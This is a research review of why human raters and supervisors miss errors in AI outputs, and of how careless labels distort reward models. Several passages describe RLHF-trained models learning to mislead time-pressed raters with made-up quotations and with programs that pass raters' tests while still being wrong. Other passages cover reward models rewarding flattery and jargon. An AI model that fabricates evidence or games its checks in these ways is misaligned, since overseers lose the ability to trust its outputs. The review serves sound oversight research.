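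| Raters | Human lead in coherence | Human lead in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, rating the two kinds separately | 0.65 points | 1.28 points |
| Crowd workers, rating the two kinds separately | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Crowd workers, seeing both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The crowd workers' results varied with the day they rated the human stories, and on the worst day they barely distinguished human stories from AI stories for relevance. Some workers hardly read the stories. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, which is about how long an average adult needs just to read 150 words.

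When Karpinska and colleagues removed these fast workers from one day's results, the coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, while the relevance score hardly changed. Low effort seems to explain part of the gap between workers and teachers. The researchers didn't report the same filter for the GPT-2 stories, so its effect on how well the workers' ratings distinguish human stories from GPT-2 stories is unknown.

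In the last row of the table, a new group of crowd workers with the same qualifications closed about two-thirds of the gap with the teachers just by seeing the stories side by side. A worker who sees only incoherent stories may start to grade them generously, and seeing a good story next to a bad one corrects that. The teachers had the same difficulty at first, and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard.

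This is good news for preference data, where raters always see two answers. But a comparison can only reveal a problem that the answers don't share. This limit matters most for omissions, like those in Tamber and colleagues' privacy study, because an omission leaves no false sentence for the rater to find. To test whether raters catch omissions, a company should leave the same important fact out of both answers and ask whether anything is missing.

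### Three minutes for a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a strict time limit. In one task, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to pick the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage, an AI model's choice, and the model's argument for that choice. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether an AI-written program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

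Raters judged outputs from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. For passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the training, both based on human judgments. One was trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgments of similar arguments. The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

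| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the model more accurate, but it made raters much more likely to approve its mistakes. It is unlikely that this happened because raters put in less effort. They earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes on the model's answers from both before and after training. When checking programs, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

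Time clearly limited what raters could check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,750 words, which an average adult would need 16 minutes to read. At that pace, raters could read less than a fifth of a passage in three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues tried only one limit per task, so the experiment can't show how many more errors raters would have caught with ten minutes or an hour.

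The wrong answers became more persuasive after training. The time limit stayed the same, so it doesn't explain the increase. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its invented evidence looked relevant. It supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. Searching the passage would expose the invented quotations but not the real ones taken out of context.

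The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while its wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on testing. These raters did check the programs, but their checks falsely reassured them. This result came partly from how the model was trained. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose easy tests because raters in a pilot study had mostly used simple ones.

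The training for the passage task had more serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports from an inspection of the code that it cut the passages so short that the model couldn't work out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. This made it close to impossible for the model to learn to answer correctly, so it could only learn to sound correct.

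Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, which undermines the claim that ordinary training produced the effect. They didn't repeat the experiment with human raters, and they agree that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers. The raters' mistakes in the original experiment still show that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers when the arguments are better.

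### Bugs that survive a long review

More time doesn't guarantee that raters will find an error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement.

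Other raters from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code, consult manuals or decline a task. A typical review took about 50 minutes. Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

McAleese and colleagues read the raters' reviews and attributed most of the difference to three causes. The most important was that raters made fewer comments than the AI. The second was that they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was that some bugs were very hard to find. This ranking is the researchers' judgment, since they didn't vary the causes separately.

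A rater who spent fifty minutes probably didn't just click through, but if their review is short, they may have stopped after finding one serious problem, or kept looking and found nothing else. Researchers could tell these apart by offering to pay the rater for each additional real bug they find after submitting the review. A rater who quickly finds two more had probably stopped early.

Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes AI models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues compared them with bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT output, and the planted ones were harder to find and more severe on average. A catch rate for planted bugs may therefore understate how well raters catch natural ones. But the comparison left out every natural bug that nobody caught, which could make natural bugs look easier to find than they are. The code was also short, and the researchers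 didn't test bugs spread across many lines or files, which matter more now that AI agents work on whole projects.

### Raters who trust the AI's critique

If an AI critic finds more errors than a rater does, an obvious remedy is to show the rater its critique. At OpenAI, raters who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than raters working alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with, and their finished reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own but more than those by unaided raters. They added new comments less often than they kept or removed CriticGPT's.

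OpenAI also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

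The two groups of answers weren't comparable, so the results don't show that critiques make raters four times as good at finding errors. CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group as suspicious, so they probably contained more errors. Some raters may also have accepted false criticisms, which couldn't be identified without an answer key. To measure the benefit of critiques, OpenAI would have needed to give the same flagged answers to some raters with the critique and to others without it.

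In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked raters on Prolific to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and compared their ratings with those of trained fact-checkers. One group worked alone, and nine other groups, of about 72 people each, got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

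| What raters saw from the AI | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is a rough figure calculated from this group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The AI's verdict helped raters when it was right and misled them when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that it could be wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out over the whole set.

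Search results and quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The evidence for this improvement is modest, since it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The statistical evidence that wrong verdicts did harm is much stronger.

Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of AI help than without it. They may have spent the extra time reading the AI's explanation instead of looking for independent evidence. A company that used time on task to measure diligence would have considered these raters more diligent, including those whom the AI had misled. It would learn more from recording whether they opened a source that the AI hadn't suggested.

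The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters slowed down, but their accuracy hardly changed. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, and the other raters still followed wrong verdicts. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%, though this gain was only just statistically significant.

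This suggests that low effort wasn't the main limit on accuracy, but the bonus may have been a weak incentive. Someone who is right 67% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 80% over 36 sentences, roughly the number a typical rater completed. The full set included some easier sentences, which would have improved those odds. Even so, many raters may have thought they were unlikely to earn the bonus. Paying raters for each correct rating would have been a better test.

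Practice seemed to help more than pay did. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of this gain may be skill, since many had done similar tasks in between, but the better raters may also have been more likely to return. The later raters also worked more slowly, completing about 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first round, although the later average includes people who were reading the AI's help.

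The quotations no longer made a detectable difference for these more practiced raters. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and stated confidence, cut their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A current model would be right more often, so following it would lower their accuracy less on average. But raters would also see its mistakes less often, which could make them less likely to question it.

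### Separating effort, time and skill

To find out why raters miss errors, researchers need to change the conditions while keeping the raters the same. Wen and colleagues had the same people judge a model's outputs from before and after training, but did not change the time limit. The Google DeepMind researchers changed the pay and the tools, but compared different people from one pool.

A fuller experiment would give each rater several sets of outputs with equally difficult planted errors. The order would be random because raters improve with practice. One set would use the normal pay and time limit. Another would add a payment for each error found and a deduction for each false alarm, and a third would keep these incentives but remove the time limit. Finally, the researchers would underline the sentence or line containing each error the rater had missed and ask whether it was correct. They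 would also need to underline some correct sentences, or raters could guess that everything underlined was wrong.

Suppose a rater catches 40% of the errors under normal conditions, 45% with the payment, 65% with the payment and no time limit, and 90% after the underlining. Low effort explains few of this rater's misses, and a longer time limit would help much more than the payment. The rater also knows enough to recognize most of the remaining errors but doesn't know where to look, so an AI that points to doubtful passages without giving a verdict might help. If another rater goes from 40% to 85% with the payment alone, low effort was the main problem.

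## Quality control in practice and raters' own accounts

Companies that buy hundreds of thousands of ratings can't run an experiment on every rater. Meta and Google DeepMind have published the procedures behind two large datasets. Those procedures combined a few inexpensive checks with human review. Less is public about commercial work, where much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and raters themselves.

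### Procedures behind two published datasets

Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, who picked the best of four chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* how they checked the raters during training and the main collection.

In training, every rater completed ten practice tasks. Across all raters, 9.4% of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers had anything to do with the prompt. For example, a user asks for an essay for a school science project, and the three irrelevant answers are about a recipe, a joke and booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. Raters trained in groups of 500, and a group couldn't start the real work until it had passed at least 85% of its tests.

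Neither rule was very strict. If the tests were spread at random over the practice tasks, only about a quarter of raters would have seen two or more, so most could not have failed twice. Under the group rule, a group in which 20% of people clicked at random and everyone else was perfect would pass 85% of its tests, because someone clicking at random picks the relevant answer a quarter of the time. A rater could also pass by reading only the first line of each answer.

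Explaining choices in writing was a harder test. In training, raters explained every choice, and auditors graded the explanations in more than 1,000 conversations. At least 85% of a group's explanations had to be of medium or high quality before the group could move on. During the main collection, raters explained 28% of their choices, about 19 for a typical rater, who made 67 comparisons. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same ones, or seemed to be using AI. They removed more than 350 raters over the whole project, roughly one in ten, but don't report how many were removed for each reason.

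Some of those raters may have been diligent. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, but everyone had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could read them. An Italian rater who had read all four answers might write a vague explanation, which could look like low effort, or have a chatbot translate a good one, which could look like AI use. Letting people write in their own language and translating the reasons for the auditors would have avoided some of this.

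At Google DeepMind, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked Prolific workers how harmful they found AI-generated images. Each rater judged about 50 images plus five checks, such as an ordinary photo of an Irish dog, where the expected answer was "not at all harmful". The researchers first set aside 20 people who had answered too few items. They then flagged raters for any of five reasons:

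- low accuracy on the checks
- less than 20 minutes on the whole study
- fewer than two written comments
- inconsistent answers
- more than 35 answers of "not harmful"

The last flag existed because all five checks had the same right answer. Someone who marked everything harmless without looking would pass them all and be perfectly consistent. But a careful rater could also find 36 images harmless. For 366 of the dataset's 1,000 images, five raters trained in safety policy had all judged the image safe. The flag therefore can't distinguish low effort from honest disagreement, so a person had to look at the rater's work.

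The reviewers considered whether a mistake on a check had a reasonable explanation, whether the type of harm selected fit the image, and whether the rater's answers were formulaic. They also looked for raters who spent less than 10 to 15 seconds on most images but occasionally paused for a long time, which would make their total time look plausible. A thoughtful comment could keep a flagged rater from being excluded. The researchers had recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 demographic groups, or 690 to 750 in all. Their main results cover 637, so they seem to have excluded between 8% and 15%.

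The researchers paid all participants who finished and kept the excluded raters' answers in the public dataset. Both decisions limit the harm of wrongly excluding someone, because that rater is still paid and other researchers can test whether the exclusions changed the results. The exclusions may well have done so, since removing people who find little harmful would raise the average harm score even if all of them had been careful.

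Adding a plainly harmful item to the checks would have caught the rater who marks everything harmless. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how researchers collect labels, includes an example from a project about offensive tweets. Each batch of 40 questions contained five checks: one instruction to pick a particular answer, two repeated questions, one clearly inoffensive tweet and one highly offensive tweet. The researchers threw out any batch with two or more mistakes on these checks, 12% of their data in total. But under this rule, someone who called every tweet inoffensive would get only the offensive tweet wrong and pass both repeats, so the researchers would keep the batch unless the rater also failed the instruction.

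### What outsiders know about commercial rating

Meta and Google DeepMind collected these datasets for research and published them, so they may not be typical of the data that goes into commercial chatbots. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI's contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of replies. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

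The summary is some evidence that the contractor read the prompt, and a specific critique is some evidence that they read the replies, although a chatbot can write both.

To judge how well this works, an outsider would also need to know things such as how often raters fail gold items, how many raters the company removes, and how many of those removals are mistakes. The Meta and Google DeepMind papers give some of these numbers, but neither estimates how many removals are mistakes. That figure would be the most useful, because a procedure that removes one rater in ten could be catching most of the careless raters or removing mostly careful ones.

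### Dismissals for using AI

A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox had seen internal documents and spoken to three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data. Mercor told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

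One document sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single sign. They must not tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

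The rule against detectors seems sensible, but the signs that replace them aren't reliable either, as the surveys of crowd workers suggested. Looking at the overall pattern helps only if the signs are fairly independent, and a quick, fluent writer who likes em dashes could easily show two or three of them at once. A contractor who doesn't know the evidence can't explain it. The company could keep its methods secret and still give people a fair hearing by asking a suspected contractor to talk through a few recent ratings, since someone who read the replies should remember something about them.

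The contractors spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Their accounts are good evidence that dismissals for AI use happen, especially since Mercor says the same. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. People rarely invent a story that makes them look bad, so this dismissal was probably correct.

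The same accounts can't show how common AI use is. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Another said that when people post an example on Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But people only post examples that already look suspicious, and those who answer don't know who wrote them. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes the article at length.

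A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either ignored the replies and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

Choosing at random takes no effort, but a rater has to read the replies to find the worst one. If the contractor compared pairs of replies and did each half the time, they would pick the better reply only 25% of the time. Twenty gold items would easily expose that, unless the contractor recognized them. The account shows, at most, that one person has done this. Without the contractor's labels, it is impossible to say how often they did it or whether anyone noticed.

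### Monitoring software and suspensions

Some suppliers monitor raters' computers as well as their answers. When Mercor offered work to Katya (a pseudonym), an unemployed writer, she had to agree to install monitoring software on her computer, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Such software might confirm that someone worked the hours they billed, but that wouldn't show whether they checked the output.

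Scale AI, another supplier, faces five legal complaints over monitoring on Outlier, its platform for freelancers. The European privacy group noyb filed them in four countries on October 27, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale did not immediately respond to Reuters.

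A replay like this could show whether a rater scrolled to the end of an answer or opened a source, though it could be misread as easily as the interaction records described earlier. It could also help a wrongly accused rater, if the company let them see it. The allegations are about how much Scale collects, so they don't show whether the recordings are useful for identifying careless raters.

Workers' accounts suggest that suspensions often come without an explanation. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of the suspended workers weren't paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines, and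 support replied with what looked like a template. A manager then restored the account. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had been the only reason, which is plausible, but the report gives only the worker's side.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that platforms explain little to avoid helping scammers, and that honest workers lose their income as a result. OpenAI's reviewers keep their suspicions to themselves for the same reason. The problem is easier when a company only needs to protect its data, because it can quietly drop doubtful labels and still pay for them, as Rastogi and colleagues did. It can save suspension for cases with much stronger evidence.

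### Time limits and unclear standards

The union survey also suggests that some raters don't have time to check what they rate. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limit. That was probably their best option, since it keeps hurried labels out of the data.

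A former Outlier worker described projects with a five-minute average time and texts as long as an essay. At the average adult reading speed, five minutes is enough to read about 1,200 words, with no time left to grade the essay or write feedback. A Telus worker who reviews YouTube videos for Google said the allotted time could be five minutes for a three-hour video, which is less than 3% of its length. According to this worker, anyone who takes ten minutes is still paid for five, so a rater on $14 an hour, which other Telus workers reported earning, would in effect earn $7 an hour.

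A rater who keeps to such a limit hasn't done the checking the task required, but it would be unfair to call them lazy. Gold items would reveal the failure but not who was responsible for it.

Raters also weren't sure what counted as good work. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. One worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answer down. The worker added that managers often preferred to have people raise their average by doing more tasks than to deal with an appeal. This worker's quality score fell because of a disagreement with the reviewer, and the worker may have been right.

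Nearly half of respondents (46%) also said that several times a week or more they got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. According to the report, raters had been encouraged to skip specialized answers if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood. A diligent rater following this rule could approve a chemistry answer with a serious error. Better monitoring wouldn't improve that label, which would look just like one from someone who hadn't read the answer.

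The people who answered may not be typical. The organizers tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results. Nobody measured the quality of their labels, so the survey can't show how much the time limits harmed the data.

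### Is it the working conditions or cheating?

One view is that raters who cut corners are cheating, because they agreed to give their own judgment, took the money and submitted something else. Mercor describes raters' use of AI this way, as a breach of contract that it has to detect and punish.

The strongest evidence for this view is that some people cut corners even when the pay is decent. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and still removed about a tenth of its raters after quality checks. Rastogi and colleagues' Google DeepMind study paid $22.50 for an average of 37 minutes' work, or about $36 an hour, and still excluded at least 8%. Both paid well above the union survey's median of $15 an hour. But some of the people removed may have been careful, and neither project had a low-paid group to show whether more people would cut corners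 for less money. The Google DeepMind study also paid a flat fee, so raters earned more per hour by working faster, and someone who finished in 20 minutes earned the equivalent of $67 an hour.

Others blame the working conditions. A group of legislators argued in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review that constant surveillance and low wages harm workers and put the quality of AI systems at risk. The time limits are the best evidence for this, because raters can't check a text carefully if they don't have time to read it. Cox's contractor who admitted using AI said that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. That is a reason for low effort, but it could also be an excuse.

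Insecure work could make raters less careful even when the hourly pay is good. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who can earn $150 an hour or more but whom suppliers treat as expendable. Wilkins reports in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* that companies such as Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted operations at much lower rates. The threat of dismissal is a weak reason to work carefully if the job might disappear next week regardless. One worker in the union survey said that people were let go at random, whether they did good or bad work.

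Job insecurity also encourages people to work when they are too tired to do it well. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she started. When Mercor offered her another, judging chatbot conversations, she joined an introductory call on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Her last ratings that night may well have been worse than her first, even if she meant to do them properly.

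Not everyone depends on the work this much. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform data workers, in which 73% belonged to a group that often worked only temporarily or sporadically. Some treated the work as a pastime, a bit like playing Candy Crush. Financial pressure is a less convincing explanation for carelessness among such workers, who may not take the task very seriously.

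Both views are probably right about different raters. Working conditions are a better explanation when raters have five minutes for an essay than when someone with hourly pay and plenty of time pastes everything into a chatbot. A supplier could find out which kind of rater is more common by doubling the time limit for a random half of its raters and comparing the two halves' scores on gold items. Raters who had been short of time should improve, while those who were avoiding the work would mostly leave the extra time unused.

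### What approval rates show about checking

People who supervise AI agents are often ordinary users, and no supplier checks their work. The main published evidence on how carefully they supervise comes from Anthropic's figures, cited at the start. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests, and paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they reviewed.

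The 97% approval rate is very weak evidence about whether users checked the requests, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also refuse harmless requests, for example when they want the agent to try a different approach. The table assumes that one request in 100 is dangerous.

| User | Approval rate | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
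| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 97% | 3% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers, and refuses 2.9% of harmless requests | 97% | 13.6% |
| Catches every dangerous command, and refuses 2% of harmless requests | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only the dangerous commands | 99% | 100% |

Three of these users have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous command and another catches almost none. The user who makes no mistakes approves more requests than any of those three. A company therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a user checked the requests.

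The planted commands are much better evidence, but they don't separate diligence from skill. Assuming testers refused every command they recognized as dangerous, the 13.6% refusal rate could mean that they read 13.6% of the planted commands and recognized the danger in all of those, or that they read twice as many and recognized it in half. Showing testers the approved commands again, like the underlined errors in the experiment proposed earlier, would help distinguish these explanations.

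Approval times could also help if the company compares them with the length of the request, as it can with reading times for chatbot answers. Nobody can read a 40-line script in a second, so approving one that fast is good evidence that the user didn't check it, unless they had already watched the agent write it.

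## What low-effort labels do to reward models

Quality checks miss some careless raters, so the training data includes labels from people who didn't read the responses they compared. The harm depends largely on how those raters chose. Random guesses weaken a reward model's preferences but usually don't reverse them, while choices based on length or tone can teach the model to prefer the worse answer.

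### Coin flips and surface cues

Suppose one answer's true reward is 2 points higher than another's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, careful raters prefer the better answer 88% of the time. If raters choose at random on 30% of comparisons, that falls to 77%, and a reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of about 1.2. The better answer still scores higher, as it would with any share of random choices below 100%.

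| True gap | Careful raters pick the better answer | With 30% coin flips | Gap the labels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 85% | 1.7 |

Random labels make a reward model underestimate large quality gaps the most. If raters flip a coin on 30% of comparisons, even a very bad answer wins 15% of the time by luck, so the model scores a disastrous answer only slightly below a poor one. More labels can make up for some of the damage. On close pairs, a company needs about twice as many labels (1/0.7²) to recover the lost precision.

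Now suppose a short answer is correct and a long one is wrong. Careful raters choose the short answer 80% of the time, and careless raters always choose the long one. If c is the share of careless raters, the short answer wins 0.8(1 − c) of the comparisons, which falls below half once c passes 37.5%. With half the raters careless, it wins 40%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.4 below the long answer instead of 1.4 above. More labels from the same mix of raters only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order. If the careless raters had flipped coins instead, the short answer would have won 65% of the comparisons.

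The share of careless raters needed to flip the majority depends on how obvious the error is. If careful raters pick the short answer 95% of the time, that share is 47%. If they pick it only 60% of the time, it is 17%. Fewer careless raters are therefore needed to make an answer with a subtle error win, because careful raters often miss such errors too.

Careless raters can bias a reward model even when they don't change which answer the majority prefers. Suppose two answers are equally good, and 20% of raters pick the longer one without reading while the rest split evenly. The longer answer then gets 60% of the votes, which teaches the reward model to score it about 0.4 higher (in log-odds) for length alone. A language model trained on that reward can raise its score on every prompt by writing more.

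### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers usually study bad labels by corrupting some of the labels in a dataset. In an early example, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They used a larger reward model to choose the better answer in each pair, treated its choices as the correct labels, then corrupted up to half of them. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model straight from the comparisons, so their results don't directly show how bad labels affect reward models.

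Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than half the time. A rater who flipped a coin on 90% of comparisons and labeled the rest correctly would produce that error rate, since a coin flip is wrong half the time. The damage grew faster as the labels got worse. Below 30% wrong labels, another 10 points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30.

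Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: flipped labels spread evenly over all pairs, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in the score of each answer. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. But none of the three favored long or confident answers.

They also considered a kind of error from robotics research, in which the rater judges only the last part of each option, but rejected it because people don't usually judge text that way. The opposite habit is realistic, since the raters that de Langis and colleagues observed skipped words mostly toward the end of each answer. Labels from people who stop reading halfway contain almost no information about errors in the second half, so training on them does little to teach a reward model to penalize those errors.

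Two newer experiments trained reward models on altered labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the training labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped 10% to 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The table converts Wu's swaps into the equivalent share of coin-flip labels and gives results for the smaller of two reward models, which has 86 million parameters.

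| Share of labels from coin flips | Accuracy lost, *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Accuracy lost, Wu |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 3.9 points | – |
| 40% | – | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 8.6 points | – |
| 60% | – | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 31.1 points | 17.4 points |

Wu's accuracy losses look smaller mainly because that reward model started closer to chance, about 17 points above it compared with 34 for the other. When coin flips replaced 50–60% of the labels, each model lost about a quarter of its margin over chance. Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which random labels shrink the gaps but keep the order.

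Accuracy can understate the damage. In Wu's experiment, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved with 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters. A developer can restore the gap by doubling all the scores, so changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels, although its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

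Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used the model trained on the original labels to score the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as the labels got worse, and disappeared when half of them were wrong. Yet every model trained on corrupted labels gave its own choices higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the judging model was trained on the original labels, this test can't reveal errors in those labels.

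In another version, Wu swapped the labels only on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. This did far more harm than swapping 30% at random, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. The results probably differ because Wu reversed all of those close pairs, which trained the model consistently on the wrong answer, while a rater who guesses gets half of them right. Wu's experiment is therefore more like raters following a surface cue than raters guessing.

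Wu suspects that real labels are unreliable enough for these levels of corruption to matter, partly because of a test with 50 people on Prolific. Participants chose between two answers in each of 20 comparisons and then explained some of their choices. For four of the comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases. But they had already chosen by then, so the result doesn't show that their labels were wrong. It is a better reason to doubt explanations that raters write on a later screen.

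*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly flipping a fixed share of pairs as a standard way to simulate bad labels, but random flips are the mildest kind of carelessness in the worked examples. None of the experiments described here simulated raters who always pick the longer or more confident answer, so their reassuring results apply only to raters who click at random, not to raters who skim.

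### How much bias comes from careless raters?

Reward models favor surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI rewrite answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared four reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs for each feature. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. They differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time for lists, which suggests that people liked the lists too. The models chose flattering answers about as often as people did.

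The training data contained only some of this bias. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. The labels therefore favored jargon only very slightly, yet the trained models clearly favored it. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. So training seems to have exaggerated weak patterns in the labels. Some of the labels may not have come from raters, because the collection combines several datasets, including synthetic ones.

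Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models respond to confidence and to agreement with the user. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a model could answer correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

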